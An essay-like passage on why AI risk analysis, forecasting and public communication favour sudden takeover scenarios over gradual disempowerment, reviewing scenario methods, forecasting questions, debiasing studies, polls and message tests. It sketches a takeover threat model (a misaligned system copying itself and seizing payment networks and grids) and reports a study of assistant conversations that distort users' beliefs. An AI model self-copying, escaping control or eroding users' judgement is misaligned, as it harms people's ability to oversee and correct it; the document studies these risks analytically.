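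The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. Its staff reduced the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers to about ten typical scenarios, mostly by ruling out pairs and triplets of answers. Ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, so one poor judgement can wrongly exclude many combinations. CFG acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, and it asked outside experts to look for blind spots.

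Slow scenarios can disappear at this stage. CFG dropped job loss from its nine questions because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. But two countries with equally autonomous AI could lose very different numbers of jobs if their laws and taxes differed. In its 2026 update, the Government Office for Science instead separated job displacement from adoption and made it a sixth uncertainty. But its scenarios stop at 2030, too early to capture much of a process that takes decades.

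Relying on past events can also exclude risks that make poor stories. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which concerns AI-assisted cyberattacks, uses historical data to cut the number of scenarios and then selects the "most salient". That is reasonable for cyberattacks, which have a long record, and the method also adds some novel cases. Applied to AI risk as a whole, the same rule would remove gradual disempowerment because it has never happened.

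A team can also look for gaps in an existing classification of risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six well-known risks by seven features, including who acts, whether they intend harm, and whether the harm comes from one AI agent or from many interacting ones. These features allow 192 combinations, and the six risks cover only some of them. One combination they leave out is an unintended failure of many unreliable systems that indirectly affects outsiders. For example, hospitals in rich countries might use AI tools that make small recording errors, and research based on those records might mislead doctors in countries that never bought the tools.

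Classifications can exclude diffuse risks too. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper behind the MIT database, sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment. Its compilers coded 1,480 of 1,725 potential risks this way. They left out "damage to political and economic institutions" because the description was too broad. A team that finds a description this broad should ask someone to rewrite it as several specific risks before discarding it. The team would also need to add speed to the classification, since sorting harms by whether they come before or after deployment doesn't separate one that takes a week from one that takes 40 years.

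### Looking for hazards in a working system

Grids produce scenarios for the whole world, but a team can also examine a particular organisation by studying how people control an AI system and how that control might weaken. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* for a typical AI company that uses AI agents to write its code. They rejected fault trees and similar diagrams, which trace an accident back to a broken part and assume a clear triggering event, because a gradual loss of control may have neither.

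*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with the older practice of listing each way a component could fail and estimating how likely that is. STPA starts from the losses that people want to avoid, then examines who controls what, and what information they receive.

Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system decide claims, and officials can overturn its decisions. The loss to avoid is claimants being unable to get a wrong decision changed. Officials control this risk by overturning wrong decisions, and they use appeals to choose which decisions to review. An analyst would then ask what could make this control ineffective. Even if the software has no faults and officials make no mistakes, the officials might have too many cases to read, claimants might stop appealing, or experienced staff might retire without passing on their skills.

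Carlucci and colleagues found gaps of this kind in what AI companies publish. For example, the companies' public documents name someone who can extend the use of an AI system but nobody with the power to reduce it. Reviewers check each change to the code, but nobody is clearly responsible for checking the combined effect of the changes. The companies may have people in these roles without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that other analysts working from the same documents would probably find different hazards.

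*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends working both forward from what an AI system can do and backward from the harm. Working backward suits slow scenarios because the outcome is often easier to describe than the beginning. A team could imagine a country where a large majority wants a policy changed and can't change it, then ask what could have led to that.

These methods still depend on who uses them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) notes that scenario analysis gives no guidance on which driving forces to include, so the result depends heavily on what the participants know. Even with a well-designed grid, five computer security specialists may fill the cell for "many organisations, competition, decades" with a cyberattack.

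### Writing out the neglected scenario

A generated scenario is usually described in a single line, while the famous ones have whole books written about them. In 2022 the philosopher Magnus Vinding made three proposals for addressing this problem. He was writing about risks of suffering on an enormous scale, but the proposals apply to any set of future risks.

His first is to avoid concentrating on whichever risk seems greatest. Someone who gives three hypotheses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% tends to act as if the first were true, although the other two together are just as likely. His second is to write concrete scenarios for any class of risk that people have explored much less than the others. His third is to seek criticism from people who don't share the group's outlook. For gradual disempowerment, that might mean a tax official, a historian of the welfare state and an economist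 who thinks the idea is mistaken.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists what a well-formed scenario should contain, and this list helps a team write two scenarios to the same depth. The table applies it to the two scenarios that opened this subject.

| Element | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating hazard | A company trains a system with aims it didn't intend | Firms find that AI managers cost less than human ones |
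| Conditions | The system can reach outside servers | Firms that keep human managers lose customers |
| Events in order | It copies itself, then seizes payment networks and power grids | Wages shrink, the state comes to live on taxes from AI firms, and ministers stop being able to check AI advice |
| Barriers | Security staff, who may or may not notice the copying | Strikes, courts and elections, which may weaken as the state needs people less |
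| Final harm | Nobody can remove the system from power | Voters can't change economic policy even when most of them want to |

The first row is hard to fill in for a slow scenario because the definition requires a single hazard or initiating event. Allowing a starting condition is better than inventing an event. Chin observes that the starting condition in this case, AI that can do many kinds of work, is something most people want, so the possible remedies come later in the chain.

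Even an author who sets out to describe a slow risk may end up illustrating it with a sudden event. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms erased almost $1 trillion of share value and prices then recovered, all in under half an hour. His point is that the move to automated trading took years. But the example is memorable because of the crash, and gradual disempowerment might never produce one. A state that is funded by oil and ignores its citizens would be a closer comparison.

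### Measuring slow change

Once a team has written down a slow scenario, it can look for numbers that would change if the scenario were coming true. Kulveit and colleagues suggested the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Such a measure needs careful rules for counting decisions. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a year about credit cards, together worth $10 million, and ten about closing branches, together worth $40 million. If AI makes all the card decisions and none of the others, it makes 99.9% of the decisions by number but 20% by value.

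Labour's share of national income is easier to obtain, because governments already publish it, with data going back decades. But a recession, a rise in corporate market power or a new way of counting the self-employed can also change it. It measures income, not influence, so a fall is a reason to investigate further.

Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in people's use of AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

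Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. Users also approved of these cases more than the average conversation, so companies that train their models to please users might make the problem worse.

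In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. A change in who uses the assistant, or for what, could explain the increase. For example, if the rate stayed at 8% for personal conversations and 1% for all others, growth in personal conversations from 5% to 10% of the total would raise the overall rate from 1.35% to 1.7%. A team that tracks this indicator should therefore report the rate for each type of conversation separately.

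The link to gradual disempowerment is also indirect. Two of the study's four authors helped write the original paper on that scenario, and they describe it as more permanent and structural than anything a single conversation can show. They suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The study does not test this, but it shows that researchers can define a vague concern, count cases of it and track how they change over time.

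### Why clean questions favour events

Forecasting questions are about where things are going, whereas indicators describe the present. A good question has a date, a source and wording that lets two strangers agree on the answer. "Will an AI-caused accident kill at least 50 people before 2035?" meets that standard, but two careful judges could read the same newspapers and disagree on "Will people have lost meaningful influence over their government before 2035?" An editor who applied the standard fairly to 20 drafts of each type might accept 16 of the first and 4 of the second, so 80% of the published questions would be about events.

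The time a question takes to resolve has a similar effect. Forecasters want to learn how well they did, and organisers want results while they still have funding, so both prefer questions that resolve within a few years.

### Three sets of questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, so neither definition covers a world in which everyone is alive but powerless.

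The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left a tiny population or economy for at least a million years. When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including a severe decline in wellbeing, the two groups' median answers were about 40% and 30%. Much of the gap therefore came from the kind of outcome and the deadline. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, but they considered only questions that would resolve by 2030, which favours early signs of fast scenarios.

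The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel answers a wider range of questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its answers from May and June 2026. Most of the questions concern events or thresholds. For instance, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. But one asked how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would classify as authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are classified that way now. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two more would join them.

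This is a good way to make a slow political change resolvable, though it has gaps. The index runs from 0 to 10, and a country counts as authoritarian at 4 or below, so a fall from 8.1 to 4.1 would not change the answer. A country might also keep a high score if it still held free elections but its ministers could no longer check the AI advice they acted on.

The same panel has forecast slower economic changes. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces a question that relies on a regular St. Louis Federal Reserve study or, if necessary, a similar one chosen by an expert panel. Experts predicted a rise in the share from 4% in 2025 to 18% in 2030.

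Making a broad scenario resolvable can also change what forecasters are predicting. One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the answers are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. A reply from the institute's side accepted that its report should describe the result more carefully, and added that other questions covered extreme outcomes better.

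Only some of the questions in Arb Research's *Long list of AI questions* reached Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Arb Research noted that fewer of them would suit Metaculus, which wants explicit and rigorous questions, than a looser betting site. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series* describes the subset, which covers subjects such as frontier models, company safety teams and the EU's AI law. Metaculus has since added more questions on slow change. Its collection on jobs, described in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, includes forecasts for a world without further AI progress, which help to separate the effect of AI from other trends. However, jobs are only part of gradual disempowerment, and none of these collections focuses on whether people could still take decisions back.

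A team can decide how many questions to give each type of risk before drafting any. With 12 questions, it might reserve four each for takeover, misuse and slow decline. If a question about slow decline proves hard to write, the team then has to keep working on its wording rather than replace it with an easy one about an attack. The team should also measure harm in more than deaths. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked its experts to judge every risk across the same ten areas, which included democratic norms, civil rights and privacy as well as physical injury.

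### A sample question on gradual disempowerment

The following question combines an economic sign with a political one: *Will people's role in the US economy and federal government have shrunk sharply by the end of 2040?*

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Economic condition | Labour's share of income in the nonfarm business sector, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports it, averages at least 10 percentage points less in 2039 and 2040 than in 2025 |
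| Political condition | In a random sample of 1,000 federal decisions from 2040 on disability benefits, tax audits and visas, AI systems made at least half without an official examining the case first |
| Answer | Yes if both conditions hold, and no if either fails |
| Source for the sample | A study by the Government Accountability Office or, if there is none, one that the organiser commissions from a university |
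| Revised figures | The organiser uses the figures available on 31 December 2041 |
| Sudden takeover | The organiser cancels the question if AI systems or a small group seize control of the federal government before the end of 2040 |

A few powerful companies could be enough to meet the economic condition, and the political one could be met just because the government had bought efficient software. Requiring both is more informative, but a "yes" would still not prove that people had lost control. A follow-up question should ask whether any agency that tried to return these decisions to officials managed it within a year. The organiser could also ask about 2030, with thresholds of two percentage points and a tenth of decisions, so that forecasters get some feedback before 2041.

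### Whether the corrections work

Psychologists have tested several ways of improving judgement, but seldom on people who assess catastrophic risks. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a single training session on common biases, using a video or a computer game. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave similar training to graduate students, some before and some after they completed an unannounced business case modelled on the *Challenger* launch decision. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament less than an hour of training in probability.

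Another technique is to **consider the opposite** by looking for reasons your first judgement might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low figure, and asked some to say what was wrong with that figure. In a **premortem**, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Beth Veinott and colleagues (2010) compared premortems with other ways of criticising a plan for a flu epidemic.

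| Correction | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training game | Volunteers | At least 32% less bias at once and 24% less after two months or more |
| Training video | Volunteers | At least 19% less bias at both times |
| Similar training, unannounced test | 290 graduate students | 29% less likely to choose the worse option |
| Probability training | Volunteer forecasters | Forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate |
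| Considering the opposite | Car experts | Gap between high and low groups fell from about 1,000 to 350 German marks |
| Premortem | 178 students | Larger fall in confidence than with other methods |

These results are encouraging, but none shows that a team will divide its attention better. Morewedge and colleagues trained people to avoid six biases, including confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what you already think) but not the availability heuristic. The premortem study measured confidence, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the less confident students were closer to the truth. Of the six results in the table, only the one on considering the opposite comes from experts, and they were valuing a car. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that AI developers should have to document several risks before choosing which to work on, and that each policymaker should receive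 a list of options in a different random order. Both ideas would take few resources, but Roy-Stang and Davies have not tested either on AI risk.

Scenario exercises can distort even experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which specialists considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%, as the unpacking effect would predict. The experts most willing to consider different points of view inflated their estimates the most, apparently because they could see how almost any scenario might happen.

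Vinding's second proposal could have the same effect. Writing out a gradual disempowerment scenario may correct an estimate that was too low or push it too high, and a second inflated estimate doesn't fix the first. A team should therefore use the new scenario to find missing causes and indicators, then make its probabilities add up to 100% before using them to divide a budget.

### How the corrections can fail

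A team that has learned to distrust vivid stories may start to favour dull ones. Suppose it gives takeover and gradual disempowerment a 10% chance each, and both estimates are sound. It then halves the first because the story is exciting and doubles the second because it is boring. It now wrongly treats gradual disempowerment as four times as likely as takeover. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty (1995) found that people correct for the influence they *think* something has had on them, even when it has had none. Since the evidence that vividness distorts probability estimates is mixed, a fixed discount for exciting scenarios has little justification. Changing an estimate should require a specific reason, such as a missing cause or a step counted twice.

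Indicators fail when people have a reason to improve the number. If a law limits the share of decisions that AI may make alone, an office can have one official click "approve" 400 times a day, which leaves 72 seconds per case in an eight-hour day. The office's figures would still show that a human made every decision. An auditor could test the official's reviews by secretly adding 50 cases with obvious mistakes and counting how many the official catches. Measures of AI conversations have a similar weakness, because the companies that hold the data also build the assistants. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify conversations with Claude. On a scale with only four levels, its ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time. Outside researchers with access to the same conversations would provide a better check.

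Long lists of risks fail because people don't read them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a language model to write up to five risk scenarios for each of 2,078 job tasks, 8,356 in all. Starting from ordinary tasks is a good way to find harms that make poor stories. But at five minutes per scenario, reading them all would take one person about 700 hours, or more than 17 working weeks.

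Someone has to shorten such a list, and may again favor familiar scenarios. A team can guard against this by randomly sampling the rejected scenarios and asking a person who took no part in the selection to argue for each one in the sample. If ten of 500 rejected scenarios deserved to stay, a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would take about four hours.

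## Telling the public about slow and structural risks

Most voters and politicians will never read a risk assessment. They learn about AI risk mainly from stories, and whoever tells the stories has to decide how vivid to make them. Suppose a campaigner wants people to care about gradual disempowerment, a neglected risk. She could explain how a state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies, but most of her audience would stop listening. Or she could describe a man who loses his disability benefit because of an AI system's decision and can't find an official with the power to restore it. More people will listen to this story, but some will conclude that the danger is faulty benefits software, or that such cases are already common.

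### Stories about a single victim

Tabi Ward tested the effect of such stories in an experiment for her honours thesis, which she and her colleagues describe in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote short stories about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. ChatGPT produced the first drafts in June 2023, and the researchers edited them for consistency. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

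Every story raised concern, and the versions with an individual victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the concern scale (P = 0.016). With that many participants, this P value implies a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If two otherwise similar people each read a different version, there is about a 53% chance that the one who read about the victim would end up more concerned.

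Participants also rated how vivid the story was and how much control they felt over the risk. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through another variable, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points and control for almost none. The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance, so Ward and colleagues say that vividness fully explains the effect. But they varied the type of victim, not vividness itself, so sympathy for the victim could have raised both the vividness ratings and the concern.

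According to one figure caption in the post, the stories about individuals seemed *less* vivid, which contradicts the text. The caption is probably wrong, because the regression results agree with the text. If the caption were right, vivid stories would have made people less concerned.

The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was hypothetical, whereas the others came from news reports, so a story does not have to be true to be effective. But Ward and colleagues do not include a slow loss of influence among the risks they name. A reader who commented on a copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* also doubted that the result applied to existential risk, where very specific stories seemed to backfire.

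### Which risks move the public

Ward and colleagues compared two ways of describing the same risk, whereas Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared different risks in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. This second team works for the campaign agency Blue State, CFG, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They wanted to create "policy demand" for AI regulation, so they looked for messages that would get people to sign petitions or contact politicians.

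In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

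This method shows only which messages people prefer. Even if all 18 messages had alarmed everyone, one theme would still have come last. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe did raise people's ratings of existential risk. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

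Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond poorly to dangers they haven't experienced. Someone who has spent years discussing how an AI system might escape can picture a takeover in detail, but many other people find the idea abstract or think it belongs in a film. What they do know is how it feels to lose a job or worry about a child. Researchers therefore can't use their own reactions to judge what the public will find vivid.

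However, the test didn't measure vividness. People may be able to picture a robot uprising clearly but not believe it will happen. Telling a story wasn't enough either, since a first-person message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health.

These results are more encouraging than they look for people who warn about gradual disempowerment. That scenario could begin with job losses, the theme that moved respondents most, even though it seems dull compared with a takeover.

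### Polls from 2026

The message test predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and later polls suggest that fear of losing control of AI is now widespread. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Two other polls compared different kinds of risk.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. In an AP-NORC poll described in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting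 workers.

These polls don't contradict the message test, because respondents could call every risk important without choosing among them. Opinion may also have changed over the summer. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk still comes last.

Many people were already worried about slower changes before the break-in. In June, 71% of adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In May, large majorities in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. The belief about power is close to the worry about concentrated power that many researchers consider hard to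 explain.

People can make a diffuse risk vivid without help, as a truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll did. He worried most about losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, so he could picture the more dramatic kind of danger too.

Some audiences do respond strongly to existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. But this audience was unusual in already giving a 50% chance of catastrophe, and listening to a long discussion is very different from reading one sentence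 in a survey.

### Showing slow change without a villain

A storyteller could make gradual disempowerment more exciting by adding an AI system that schemes to take away people's influence. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require any system to scheme, so the audience would learn about a different danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like descriptions may make imaginary AI agents vivid, but says their effect on public fears needs more research.

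Climate researchers have found a way to make slow change noticeable without a villain. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town where residents skate on a lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

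| Study | Measure | Temperature graph | Lake graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town | Impact of climate change (1–10) | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Fictional town | Change in temperature (1–10) | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Five real lakes | Impact of climate change (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| A second fictional town | Saw a point of sudden change | 56% | 73% |

People who saw only the lake graph thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference in perceived impact. Part of the effect might have come from sadness about the lost skating, so Liu and colleagues also tried replacing "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". The wording mattered when the trend was unclear but made little difference when the trend was obvious.

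The researchers think the lake graph works partly by creating an "illusion" of sudden change. The chance of freezing fell at a steady rate, but years with ice gave way to years without it, and many people saw a turning point. A statistical model that searches for sudden shifts was also more likely to find one in the lake data, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the illusion. Participants saw each graph once, in a study that took about two minutes, and nobody tested whether they acted on climate change afterwards.

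Liu and colleagues advise communicators to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. To track human influence, for example, a city could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and record whether its staff could still pay benefits on time. If they managed for several years and then failed, the public would easily understand the change, and the failure would matter in itself. Other thresholds are more arbitrary. If labour's share of national income falls from 60% by half a point a year, it reaches 58% after four years, 55% after ten and 50% after twenty. A campaigner who picks the threshold after seeing the data can make the crisis begin in almost any year, so it is better to announce the threshold in advance and explain why it matters.

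*Informing the Boiling Frog*, by the researchers who ran the lake experiments, describes how the loss of an annual community tradition gave residents a clear sign of warming that they might otherwise have missed. A ministry could keep a similar before-and-after record by listing the decisions its officials made themselves in 2026 and publishing a new list every five years. New staff could then compare their own jobs with the earlier lists.

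*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to help people imagine a future policy problem in their own lives. In two experiments, on science funding cuts and satellite cybersecurity, the tool made the risk feel closer than an expert-written scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It shifted policy attitudes less reliably, by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the expert's scenario for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

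Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, and people's views on it depended more on their ideology. Gradual disempowerment has also had little coverage, but it involves taxes and welfare, on which many people have firm political views. Personal details also give people more to dispute. Someone who reads that AI will replace their manager may reject the whole scenario because they know the manager's job well enough to disbelieve that detail.

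### When a true story misleads

A vivid example is representative if it resembles most of the cases the audience takes it to stand for. Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions about benefits and gets 2,000 wrong. In 1,980 of those cases the claimant waits a few weeks for the money, and in the other 20 the claimant loses their home. Even a fully accurate story about one of the 20 will lead people to greatly overestimate the harm if they take it as a typical mistake, because only one mistake in 100 ends that way.

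Even a typical case can't represent gradual disempowerment as a whole, because the danger comes from officials in thousands of offices becoming unable to check a system's advice at the same time. A personal case can show how people lose influence, but the communicator needs other evidence to show how many people are losing it and whether they could get it back.

Comparisons can mislead in a similar way. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) uses expert forecasts to argue that the current risk from AI is like five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. If each carried 300 people, about 550,000 would die each year. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 550 million people gives the same average number of deaths, but in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody would die. The comparison helps people grasp the size of the risk, but it presents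 an uncertain disaster as a steady loss, which they would expect to see on the news.

The lake graph may make a gradual change look sudden. When shown it, 73% of people saw a sudden change in data that had none, compared with 56% for the temperature graph, though some may have meant only that a few years stood out, since the question defined a change loosely. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, an environmental news site, "We are not hoodwinking people." *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version of the study, also stresses that the graphs reflect equivalent trends and that nobody selected the data to exaggerate them. That is a good defence against a charge of cherry-picking, but it does not address the illusion of a sudden change. Such an illusion would matter more for gradual disempowerment, because people who expect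 a turning point may wait for one before they act. Showing both graphs, or writing "the change was gradual" under the lake graph, might prevent this.

Trippenbach and colleagues go further than Dubey and recommend telling stories of actual harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They want to use the availability heuristic to make AI a bigger political issue, and they accept that this may make such cases seem more common than they are. If campaigners follow this advice without saying how rare the cases are, they expect their audience to form a false belief, and they benefit from it.

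A little exaggeration might make people's beliefs about AI risk more accurate if they underestimate it, as campaigners could argue, but too much would make those beliefs less accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of some disaster and the audience believes it is 1%. A story that raises their estimate to 4% brings them closer to the truth, but one that raises it to 20% leaves them further from it than before. Campaigners seldom know which effect their story has had. Ward and colleagues measured concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people found compelling, so neither study can show whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate.

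Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about human extinction, and they hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to rules that reduce AI risk more generally. Campaigning this way is honest if the rules would also help workers and children, and if campaigns say what else the rules are for. It would be dishonest to present signatures on a petition about chatbots as support for a halt to AI research. The strategy could also fail to reduce the wider risks, because a government could satisfy supporters with age checks on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent a takeover or gradual disempowerment.

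### What to state beside the story

A communicator can keep the vivid example and add a few sentences on how likely the outcome is, how typical the example is, and what else might happen. The table gives possible wording for two stories.

| | A man can't find an official to restore his benefit | An AI system releases a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely people are to lose control of their institutions this way." | "Experts disagree widely. In one study, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and a more worried group put it at 20%." |
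| Typicality | "Most mistakes like this take a few weeks to correct. His took a year." | "This is an invented example. A takeover might not involve a virus, or kill anyone." |
| Rival scenarios | "AI could also cause harm suddenly, or governments could keep these systems under control." | "People could also lose influence slowly, with no attack at all." |

The sentence that gives a probability should make clear that it covers a takeover of any kind, not just the virus story. The story is far less likely than takeover in general, and an audience that hears 20% straight after it may think the figure refers to the virus story.

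Adding this context may barely reduce the concern that a campaigner's story raises. In Ward's experiment, statistics alone raised concern, and describing a victim instead raised it by only 0.06 points more. Nobody appears to have tested a story combined with context on AI risks. Researchers could give people a story, a story with context, or the context alone, then measure their concern and ask them how common such cases are. If people given both were as concerned as those given only the story, and answered more accurately, campaigners would have no good reason to leave the context out.
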